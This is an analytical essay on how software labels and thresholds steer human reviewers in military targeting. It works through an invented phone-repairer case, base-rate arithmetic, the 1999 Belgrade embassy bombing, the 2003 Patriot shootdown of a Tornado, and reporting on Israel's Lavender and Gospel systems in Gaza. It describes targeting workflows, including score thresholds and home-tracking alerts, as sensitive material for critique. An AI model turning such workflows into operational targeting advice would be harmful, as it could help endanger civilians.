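# How machine-driven classification steers human decisions in military targeting

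## How a machine's label can steer the person who decides

Armed forces choose what to attack through a targeting process, which the military also calls the kill chain. It runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. By the 1990s the US Air Force had divided it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, according to *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on targeting as a form of bureaucracy. Software now does much of the early work by sorting people, buildings and vehicles into categories, and an officer later approves or rejects what follows from the category.

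The officer's screen might show a man's name, photograph and address with the word "fighter", and then the outline of a building with the word "depot". The officer responds to each file by pressing one of two buttons. Because the file is already labelled, the officer isn't asked to work out who the man is or what goes on in the building, only to decide whether there is a good reason to disagree with the label. This task is narrower, but it is hard to do well with a few lines of information.

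A classification pipeline is the series of steps, carried out by people and software, that turns raw data into such a label. The reviewer is the person who must approve or reject its output. Police forces, welfare offices and immigration authorities also have pipelines and reviewers.

A decision-support system gathers, labels or ranks information, or recommends an action, while a person formally decides. The system on the officer's screen is one, because nothing happens until the officer approves.

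An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to fire.

The American definitions of autonomous weapons rest on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. Academics draw a similar line between a "human in the loop" and a "human on the loop", and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and operator-supervised. The distinction has legal consequences, but it only settles whether a person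 formally decides, not how much is left to decide by the time the file arrives.

### One record from collection to strike

The man and the software in this example are fictional. He is thirty-four, repairs phones in a town where an armed group operates, and does not belong to the group.

At the collection stage, a phone mast near one of an armed group's depots logs a man's handset on eleven evenings in a month. He goes there because his sister lives two streets from the depot and cooks for him. The log records only the number, the mast and the time, so nobody later in the targeting process will learn about her.

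The next step is to match the phone number to a person. Software searches a population register and finds two men of similar age with the name on the phone contract. It rates one an 80% match and the other a 20% match, and passes on only the likelier man. In this case it picks the right one. If it had picked the wrong one, the file would look the same to the reviewer, because it leaves out the other man and his 20% score.

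Then a model scores him. It compares his record with those of men whom analysts marked as fighters in the past, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely he resembles them. He scores 0.83. Part of that comes from the mast. The rest comes from his habit of switching between handsets and exchanging short calls with dozens of people who don't know each other, which is how a courier might behave and also how a phone repairer behaves. The reviewer will not see what produced the score or what the earlier analysts meant by "fighter". If they counted the group's drivers and clerks, then men who live like drivers and clerks will also score high and be labelled "fighter" on the screen.

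Someone has set the threshold, the score above which the system treats a person as belonging to the category, at 0.80. The phone repairer scored 0.83, so the system labels him a fighter, which it would not have done at 0.79. The screen does not distinguish him from a man who scored 0.99. He is a false positive, a person or object with a label that does not apply. A commander who wants more targets can lower the threshold to 0.75 and have a longer list by the afternoon, without any new information about the people on it.

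Suppose a machine scores a man above the threshold and adds him to a list of possible targets. The list leaves out the men who scored just below the threshold, so the reviewer has no near misses to compare him with. Other units copy the list into their own databases, and an analyst who double-checks him finds him in two of them. The two entries look like agreement between separate sources, but both come from the same original list, a problem known as circular reporting.

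At review, the officer sees the name, photograph, address, label and the two supporting entries. The officer needs a reason to reject the file, but earlier steps left out every good reason (the sister, the trade, the score close to the threshold). Someone from outside the pipeline might help. The US military, for example, has had civilian harm mitigation staff, who map the civilian surroundings of targets and work to reduce and investigate civilian harm. Without such help, the officer can either send the file back and wait, or approve it.

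After the strike, somebody assesses the damage, perhaps from the air, and can confirm that the house was destroyed but not who the man was. Unless an investigator talks to his family, his file keeps its original label, and engineers may use it as an example of a fighter when they next train the model.

Field research has found a similar problem at the review stage of targeting that involved no machine learning. Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer, studied special operations targeting in Iraq. *Kill Chain* relates his finding that once a target had its own PowerPoint slide, colleagues found it harder and harder to question the assumptions behind it, because the folder kept getting thicker. Staff had plenty of ways to add information about a target but few ways to check what it was based on. A label produced by software could have the same effect, and software can produce many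 more labels than people can make slides.

### Why organisations work this way

Nothing in the hypothetical chain has malfunctioned. An officer can't read the phone logs of a million people, so a useful pipeline has to discard some data. Every large organisation relies on sorting to get work done, and people studied sorting long before this software existed.

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a sociological study of categories in medicine and government, describe a classification system as "a set of boxes" into which people put things so that some kind of work can proceed. Ideally, the boxes follow one consistent principle, do not overlap, and together cover everything. They say that no working system they have examined meets all three conditions. Their main case is the international list of causes of death. In Britain in 1650, clerks attributed 31 deaths to wolves. By 1948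 the list had separate entries for dogs and rats but none for wolves, so a doctor whose patient was killed by a wolf would have had to file the death under a broader heading. A reviewer in a targeting cell faces the same problem. A man who mends a fighter's phone is not obviously either a fighter or unconnected with fighters, but the form may offer only two boxes.

Bowker and Star also observe that categories are usually invisible to the people who use them, that changing one is slow and bureaucratic, and that each one favours some point of view and silences another. They call this dangerous but not bad, since nobody can do without categories.

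Max Weber's *Bureaucracy*, a founding text of sociology from the early twentieth century, explains why organisations should like this arrangement. Weber lists the features of a modern office: fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy, written files, and general rules that staff can learn. He argues that such an office is more precise, faster and cheaper than its rivals, much as a machine outperforms manual production. It works by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". Weber also connects the second phrase with equality before the law, though it sounds chilling next to a target list. An official who follows rules cannot so easily favour a cousin or punish an enemy, and a soldier who follows rules about whom to attack is on the whole preferable to one who acts on a grudge.

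Weber concedes in a parenthesis that the bureaucratic apparatus creates obstacles to handling each case in the way that best suits it, but he sets the matter aside as outside that discussion. He also describes the caricature of a judge as a vending machine that takes in legal documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom. He suggests that jurists angrily rejected this picture perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic court really would come close to it.

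Rules alone do not explain why a score of 0.83 should carry more weight than the opinion of an experienced analyst. The historian Theodore Porter (1996) offers the best explanation in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, an essay that restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*. He argues that organisations adopt impersonal rules and numbers in response to distrust. In the 1920s and 1930s, American accountants insisted that figures were often misleading without a professional's interpretation, but they largely lost the argument because regulators wanted standard categories that needed no such interpretation. The US Army Corps of Engineers came under similar pressure when railways and power companies attacked its estimates of what dams and canals were worth. It then fought a rival agency for more than a decade over one dam on the Kings River in California,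 where the two agencies' methods of counting costs and benefits gave different answers. Uniform methods offered a way to end such disputes, but the engineers lost their freedom to use their own judgement.

Porter thinks that this judgement remains. In accounting, he writes, the appearance of routine computation conceals many "surreptitious acts of judgment". Setting the 0.80 threshold in the invented pipeline was one such act. Somebody chose it by weighing missed fighters against wrongly flagged civilians, but to everyone downstream it looks like a technical setting. In his review of Porter's book for Issues in Science and Technology, *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz concludes that trust in numbers may depend less on how solid they are than on what experts and their clients need.

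*Kill Chain* applies Porter's argument to targeting. It argues that formal procedures only work because somebody inside them notices when a category no longer fits the case. An organisation whose authority depends on looking rule-governed can't admit this, so those judgments go unrecorded, and a reformer looking for savings can mistake them for delay and remove them. This is an essayist's argument and not a measurement, but it suggests looking at the informal checks that disappear when a process gets faster.

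Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept much of this picture, including the need for officials with some discretion and differing moral outlooks. But they deny that using AI must make responsibility disappear. Where it does, they say, people designed the institution and the software that way, and a different design could make an office easier to inspect than it was with paper records. The invented record partly supports this view. An engineer could keep the information about the second man in the register and show the reviewer what went into the score. But this helps only if the reviewer has time to read it, and the pipeline was usually introduced to save time.

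### What the label does to the reviewer

A label, and the procedure that delivers it, can steer a reviewer in at least five ways.

- It sets the starting point, so that the reviewer begins at "fighter" and looks for reasons to move.
- It selects the evidence, since the file holds what earned the label and little that would count against it.
- It makes rejection costlier than acceptance, because a refusal needs an explanation and an approval needs a click.
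- It limits time, because there is a list behind this file and somebody is waiting for it.
- It lets each stage assume that another has checked.

Only the first of these is mainly psychological, and the other four would affect even an unbiased reviewer. The first overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. Experimenters have tried to measure the size of this bias, and have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in people who discount advice because it comes from a machine.

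In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes several ways an automated system can influence the person who decides. The system settles a series of intermediate questions, such as which data matter, before the operator sees its recommendation. Operators may hesitate to overrule it because they fear the consequences for themselves if it turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

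The procedure also limits what a reviewer can do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the mathematics of computation to classify the possible arrangements, which they illustrate with a car's route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route and the driver accepts or refuses it. In endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver takes part throughout and helps choose everything from where and when to travel to how many stops to make. An officer who can only approve or reject a machine's recommendation is doing trivial monitoring. The researchers use "trivial" as a technical term, and they regard the power to stop a machine as a crucial safety role. But they expect this setup to be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage, because the person has so little else to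 do.

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the ways human review fails into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressure. Their scheme is based on formal argument and a reading of the literature, so it doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs. But four of the five groups concern something other than the reviewer, which is reason to be wary of any plan that only tells reviewers to be more careful.

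### How much a review has to catch

Suppose that 1,000,000 adults live in a territory and 20,000 of them are fighters. A classifier flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 fighters (90% of 20,000) and 9,800 other people (1% of 980,000), so about 35% of the 27,800 people flagged would not be fighters.

This surprises most people because the classifier labels 98.8% of the population correctly. But there are 49 non-fighters for every fighter, so even a small error rate among non-fighters puts many of them on the list. The share of fighters in the population is called the base rate, and the lower it is, the larger the share of the list that is wrong. With 2,000 fighters instead of 20,000, 85% of the people on the same classifier's list would be non-fighters.

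Now add the reviewers. Assume, generously, that they never reject a correct flag, and let *c* be the share of wrong flags that they catch. The share of the final list that is still wrong is then

9,800 × (1 − *c*) ÷ [18,000 + 9,800 × (1 − *c*)].

The last column of the table gives the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject or change.

| Wrong flags caught | Wrong flags left | Names left on the list | Share of the list still wrong | Override rate |
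|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,800 | 27,800 | 35% | 0% |
| 5% | 9,310 | 27,310 | 34% | 2% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 22,900 | 21% | 18% |
| 80% | 1,960 | 19,960 | 10% | 28% |

Two offices can both formally require a human to approve every target and still produce very different lists. Reviewers who catch 5% of the errors read and sign all 27,800 files but reduce the share of wrong entries only from 35% to 34%. Reviewers who catch 80% change the list a great deal, although nearly 2,000 people are still on it by mistake.

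The first office has nominal oversight, meaning that the procedure requires human approval but this approval seldom changes the outcome, because the reviewer lacks the time, information or standing to withhold it. Whether oversight is nominal depends on its effect, not on how conscientious or senior the reviewers are or whether the rules describe their approval as final. The EDPS similarly calls human involvement "meaningful" only when it improves the quality of decisions.

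Workload can push an office toward the top of the table. At ten minutes a file, 27,800 files take about 4,600 hours, or 58 eight-hour days for a team of ten. At one minute a file, the team finishes within a week, but a minute is too short to find out about a sister. A reviewer who approves everything will still be right 65% of the time, and may never learn which 35% were mistakes.

The threshold can matter as much as the reviewers do. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 70% of the fighters but wrongly flags just 0.2% of the others. The list then has 14,000 correct names and 1,960 wrong ones, so about 12% of it is wrong before anyone reviews it. The stricter setting also misses 6,000 fighters instead of 2,000. Whoever chooses the setting probably does so only once, and that decision affects civilian lives at least as much as any the reviewers make.

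Override rates need careful reading for the same reason. A low rate is harmless if the list was nearly all correct to begin with, and a high rate by itself is little evidence that reviewers are catching errors. Reviewers who rejected 28% of the files at random would match the override rate of the best office in the table, but 35% of the names left on their list would still be wrong. Somebody has to find out independently who the people on the list were to tell these offices apart.

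## The Belgrade embassy in 1999 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

At about midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 members of staff. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, and the American target folder wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that bought supplies for the Yugoslav military. People, not software, had misclassified the building by drawing lines on a map, and several rounds of human review failed to catch the error.

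Four years later, the software of an American air-defence battery in Kuwait labelled a British jet as an enemy missile, and the crew fired. Neither error involved modern machine learning, so the two cases help separate what is new about AI in targeting from the mistakes armies were already making.

### How a street address led to the embassy

The American government sent an envoy to explain the bombing to China. In *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*, Pickering (1999) said that the CIA began considering the directorate as a target in March and had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2. Because a guided bomb needs coordinates, an intelligence officer consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none showed the directorate. The newest, a US government map, had an unnamed building where the embassy now stood.

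The officer estimated the position instead. The maps did show two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these landmarks to Bulevar Umetnosti and used them to transfer the landmarks' street numbers. This method works only if building numbers line up between neighbouring streets, odd and even numbers stay on the same sides, and the sequence continues where a street changes its name. Not all of these conditions held in New Belgrade. The lines led to the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the directorate according to the official account and 440 metres according to *Kill Chain*.

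The US military teaches this technique for finding distant points in the field, where an approximate location is enough. But the result was passed on as coordinates, which look equally precise whether they come from a survey or a guess.

### What the reviewers checked

Staff next checked several databases for an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship near the coordinates. The databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and the phone book and a 1997 report on another subject both gave the right address, but nobody had copied it into the databases. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that the databases existed to catalogue targets, not non-targets, and that their upkeep was often the first thing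 cut when resources were tight. Outdated records also affected targeting in Iran in 2026.

Tenet and Pickering both argued that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. It would have, but partly by luck, because a list of protected places can show whether a protected site stands at a given spot but not whether the directorate does. If the officer's lines had ended at an insurance office, the office would have been bombed, and even a perfect list of embassies would not have exposed the mistake.

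Nobody in the formal review asked whether the directorate was there. The CIA went over the nomination in three meetings without discussing how the officer had found the building. Reviewers at the US military's European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that a mapping analyst had put into the database, which could reveal a typing error but not a wrong building. The Pentagon looked again for risks to civilians and found nothing new. Satellite images showed no flag or seal on the roof, but the embassy had none visible from above, so their absence was no evidence that the building was something else.

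Senior officers then asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, what its loss would do to the enemy, and how to limit unintended damage. They did not normally ask how anyone had located a target, according to *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999), the Pentagon's testimony at the same hearing. Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, thought they would have objected if the folder had described the method. The folder also carried no warning that the location was approximate, and reviewers took this to mean that the location was sound.

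They had some reason for confidence. Hamre put the success rate at 99.9%, with one such misidentification among some 900 targets. But this was an early count. Of the 30 cases of unintended damage on his list, three others happened because people mistakenly selected the wrong target, and investigators had not yet explained 14. Pickering said one reason nobody questioned this location was the long run of correct ones before it.

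But this folder hadn't come through the usual process. The CIA did not normally assemble target packages on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. The success rate of other offices using other methods was poor evidence about a building that one analyst had found by extending street numbers across a map.

### Why more signatures did not help

Jon Lindsay, the former naval intelligence officer whose work on targeting in Iraq came up earlier, also served during the Kosovo war. He calls what happened to the embassy file circular reporting. According to *Kill Chain*, he says the supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while amplifying a single error. In his journal at the time, he called the result "an immense error, perfectly packaged". The finished PowerPoint slide looked as well vetted as those for hundreds of other targets that NATO struck without incident.

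Circular checks can miss many more errors than independent ones. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a wrong location. If they check independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same database, which has an even chance of being right, they will all miss it half the time. Adding more reviewers who use that database doesn't improve the odds, though each new signature makes the folder look safer.

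Pickering admitted that the American target and no-strike databases were not independent of each other, so the outdated entry for the embassy appeared in both. Checking one against the other could not reveal the error.

Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, attributes the bombing to uncoordinated information practice in a tightly constrained operation. Hamre testified that nobody had the authority to attack an embassy and that everybody knew it, but that rule could not protect a building that planners did not recognize as an embassy. Planners were also under pressure to find targets. *Kill Chain* relates that General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, demanded two thousand, which made it easy to justify targets with almost any connection to the Yugoslav government.

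### The officer who telephoned

One intelligence officer did suspect that the building was the wrong one. Targeting the directorate had nothing to do with his usual job, but he came across the nomination by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he rang an officer at the task force in Naples, told him about the discrepancy and said he was trying to resolve it. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but he did not manage to pass it on before he left for two days of training. He didn't yet know that the directorate was on the target list.

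He came back on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned that the strike was due that night. He couldn't reach the man he had spoken to, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way.

What he managed to convey is in dispute. According to Tenet's CIA statement, the officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. *Kill Chain* adds that when somebody asked him specifically about collateral damage, he could not articulate a concern. He didn't know that the building was an embassy either. He could have given a good answer about whether it was the right building, but he was asked about harm to the neighbours.

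He also had to meet a higher standard than the officer who had labeled the building. That officer needed only an estimate to put it in the folder, and nobody asked for the reasoning. To get it removed, he had to find proof, reach the right person by telephone and persuade him while a bomber was in the air, all without a formal role. No senior manager heard about his doubt in time.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and Tenet commended the man who had telephoned (Dejevsky, 2000, *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*). The agency conceded that people at all levels of responsibility were to blame (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*, Voice of America). A lawyer for one of those punished complained of scapegoating. A disciplined officer who sued claimed that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew Belgrade at first hand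 (Associated Press, *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*).

### China's rejection of the explanation

Beijing never fully accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Dejevsky reported a rival view, that the United States chose the embassy deliberately because it suspected China of collecting intelligence on NATO's operation by satellite and passing it to the Serbian authorities. The official story understandably met disbelief, since the CIA selected only one target in the whole campaign and it turned out to be an embassy. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called the explanation "goofy".

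The detailed account of the embassy bombing comes from the US government, which dropped the bombs, and the CIA's two reviews were internal. But officials admitted much that embarrassed their own agencies, and the calls to Naples are more consistent with a mistake than with a deliberate strike. This evidence doesn't rule out a plan known to only a few people. Even if there was one, many reviewers who didn't know about it would have approved the embassy as a target in the belief that it was a procurement office, so the review process was weak either way.

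### Why folders grow and checks do not

In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) describes six months on the staff of an American special operations task force in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008, where he saw target folders up close. During those months the unit carried out more than 200 raids and captured more than 300 people. He found there that a target was easier to build up than to inspect.

To protect secret sources, staff rewrote intelligence reports before releasing them to analysts, and might disguise a telephone intercept as a report from an agent. This hid the information an analyst would need to tell whether two reports were really the same one. Status also mattered. The SEALs who carried out the raids ranked above the technicians who prepared the folders, and technicians could join the "hunt" by producing targets. Lindsay seldom saw anybody order them to keep quiet about weak evidence,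 and mostly they censored themselves.

Units that wanted to carry out a raid tended to submit their plans at the last minute, which left headquarters little time and made approval more likely. If headquarters objected to the intelligence, a unit could reply that the raid would be good practice for its Iraqi partners. Commanders were most likely to refuse a mission because of the danger to American troops, and they also worried about raiding a house and finding nobody home. Poor evidence against the suspect was a weaker reason for refusal.

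The legal check on the task force's missions depended heavily on which military lawyer held the post. One lawyer looked for reasons to disapprove missions. The raiders preferred her successor, who worked under the same rules but looked for reasons to approve missions.

The unit also didn't learn much from its mistakes. The spreadsheet that tracked each raid had no field for the name of the person it was meant to catch, so anyone who wanted to know how often the raids had captured the right man would have had to piece it together from scattered files in incompatible formats.

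The unit did all of this with ordinary office software. The account covers only that unit and comes from one observer, who was not neutral because his job was to argue for alternatives to raiding and he often lost. He could not measure how the raids affected the insurgency, but one of his main findings is that the unit couldn't either, and a participant is a good witness to that.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

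The Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by criteria programmed in advance.

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait with a group of coalition aircraft, killing the two British airmen aboard. The battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. These missiles home in on radar signals, so a crew that sees one approaching has reason to think it is aimed at them.

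Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio challenges, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF had failed, and investigators suspected a loss of power. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the airmen could not have known, because the equipment appeared to be working normally. The Patriot software also used a broad definition of an anti-radiation missile. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, listed both problems as contributory factors, along with rules of engagement that did too little to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had stopped working.

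The Tornado's route probably made it easier to mistake for a missile. It was approaching to land at the base from which the battery fired, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*, a volunteer-edited record. A plane on that course flies roughly towards the radar, much as a missile aimed at the radar would.

The crew saw a dot on a screen, and their system had classed it as an incoming missile. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of automated-system failures, said they were inexperienced. The Register (2004) relayed a description of them as "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions" and short of equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery was operating in "autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Here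 the phrase refers to a battery working apart from the wider air-defence network, and a person still decided to fire.

American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence. According to The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*, the British board treated the battery's misidentification as the immediate cause. It also criticised the classification criteria, the rules, the firing doctrine and the training.

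These findings can be reconciled because the crew did what the Army had prepared them to do, and the British board faulted that preparation. An operator who fired on the basis of the machine's label was following the rules, whereas holding fire would have meant risking several lives on a suspicion that the label was wrong, with no quick way to check. In an MIT thesis, McCarthy likewise analyses the shootdown as an accident of the whole system and examines how that system had drifted into a state of high risk.

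### Why an alert crew might still have fired

The crew may well have had automation bias, but some invented figures suggest that an unbiased crew could have made the same choice.

Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery during a campaign, and that one in 1,000 has a dead transponder. If the software's criteria are wide enough to match a fifth of those ten aircraft, it will label two friendly aircraft as missiles. Suppose also that the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile at the battery and the software labels it correctly. The crew will see three alarms, two of them false.

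Suppose the crew knows these odds and reasons calmly. A real missile would kill six soldiers, and a friendly jet carries two people. If they hold fire, the expected loss is a third of six, or two lives. If they shoot, it is two thirds of two, or about 1.3 lives. To minimize expected deaths, they should shoot every time, and over the campaign they would destroy two friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

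Narrower criteria would help this crew much more than telling it to trust the machine less. If the software matched only one silent aircraft in 50, a battery would average one false alarm in five such campaigns. The engineers and officers who set the criteria for the crew can do so in peacetime, with weeks to think.

FlightGlobal reported that the Ministry of Defence described the circumstances of the Tornado's loss as "unique". But in the same war, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The two losses may have had different causes, but a second such loss in a short campaign makes it harder to treat the first as a freak event.

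### What more time would have changed

With more time, or a working link to someone who knew which aircraft were returning, the Patriot crew might have discovered that the label was wrong and spared the Tornado. British officers in the coalition's air operations centre seem to have prevented similar errors that year by slowing the pace.

The reviewers of the Belgrade target had enough time to catch the error. About three weeks passed between the officer's work with the maps and the bombing, and a call to a diplomat who had served in the city could have settled the matter in an afternoon. They did not make the call because the procedure treated the location as established and required them to check other things. With another three weeks under the same procedure, they would have approved the same coordinates again.

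Pickering said that the CIA officer's method had not been used for any other target. The Patriot software in Kuwait, by contrast, applied its criteria to every object the battery tracked, so one poor choice by a programmer or a committee could endanger any friendly pilot whose transponder failed. The crew also had less information than the officials in Washington, who could have checked a phone book.

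## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel's military used at least two systems to propose targets. Lavender rates people, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings. Both are decision-support systems, because an officer still approves each strike. Accounts differ on how closely officers reviewed targets before approving them in the first weeks of the war.

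Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants, as the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call. Engineers trained it on records of known members of Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, and of the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It searches surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people for the traits of those members.

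The Gospel identifies fixed places as targets. Among other things, it recommends bombing the homes of suspected militants, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 report based on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute, makes the same distinction between the Gospel and Lavender and adds that both systems' target profiles undergo further analysis before any strike.

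Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a machine it used to find targets produced 100 new ones a day during the 2021 fighting, while staff had at times found 50 in a year. In 2014 the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks, intelligence officers told +972. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, and more than 22,000 by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military told reporters that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly and reduced civilian casualties.

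### What the officers said and how the army replied

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. Four of them said Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. The officers said an internal check had found the system about 90% accurate. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only whether the person was a man.

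The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian that the war-crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) quotes in *Expedient or Reckless?*. The IDF said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on the members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any artificial intelligence that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said that information systems are only tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions.

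Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, added that the decision to attack is a separate process, in which an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target (Schrader, 2024, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*). The IDF told +972 that there is no kill list, that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target individually, and that it does not attack when the harm would be excessive. In a statement to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

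In a paper on its data tools, the IDF (2024) also objected that the media reports relied on unidentified sources. The objection is fair, and the press coverage made the evidence look broader than it was. Schrader wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the +972 report, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian. The two outlets agreed because they relied on the same six people, the same kind of circular reporting that protected the Belgrade target folder. The White House said at the time that it had not verified the report, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. The Washington Times (2024) cautioned that Abraham is not a dispassionate observer, since Israel had bombed a close friend's home.

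The claim that a scoring system existed has better support. Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post that Lavender dates from 2020 and scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, before the war, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a machine that compares people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in footage that Abraham obtained. He stressed that people make the final decision. As head of the centre, he had no obvious reason to invent such a system.

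How officers used the scores during the war is less certain, because that part depends mostly on Abraham's six interviews.

### One name from score to strike

According to the people who spoke to the Washington Post, a person's score rises if they belong to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, change phones every few months or often move house. In peacetime, phone changes and moves might well help to find people in hiding. But by late November 2023 about 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes, and one officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. Unless engineers adjusted for this, the war itself would have made ordinary people look more like militants.

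When a person's score passes the threshold, their name goes to an officer, who listens to a recording to check whether the voice is male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice means the machine has probably made a mistake. If the voice is a man's, the officer approves the name, subject to a check on civilian harm.

Other software links a suspected militant to a family home. An officer then copies his name into a tracking program, such as "Where's Daddy?", which sends an alert when he appears to have gone home. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to strike suspected militants at home because they were easier to find there. One described pasting in hundreds of names and waiting to see whom they could kill.

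Next, officers choose a weapon. Three of the six said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects, to save the expensive ones, and such a bomb usually brought down the whole house. The officers then compare the estimated number of civilians inside with the number the army allows them to kill for a suspect of that rank. If the estimate is within the limit, the air force can bomb the house.

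The alert may be out of date by the time of the strike. In one case the officers learned that a man was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. He had moved with his family by then, and two other families with children were in the building. Another Israeli tool uses phone signals to monitor the evacuation of civilians, and Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether locations worked out from phone masts are accurate enough for military decisions.

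### What the 90% measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence behind each name.

The sample of 300 names was large enough that chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than three or four percentage points. The 90 percent accuracy figure also describes only the people on the list, so the low share of militants in the whole population doesn't inflate it. Taken at face value, it means that about 3,700 of 37,000 names were wrong.

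According to Abraham, the staff were checking for "affiliation with Hamas", which ran a government as well as an armed wing. B. took the other 10% to be people outside the armed wing, but a policeman on the Hamas payroll could pass a check for affiliation. If staff checked 300 names and found 270 affiliated, but 60 of those were policemen, clerks or rescue workers, the list would be 90% accurate for affiliation and only 70% accurate for fighters.

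The officers were unsure who counted as a member of Hamas. One asked whether the term covers a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who has left. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He thought this made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have marked these civilians as correctly identified.

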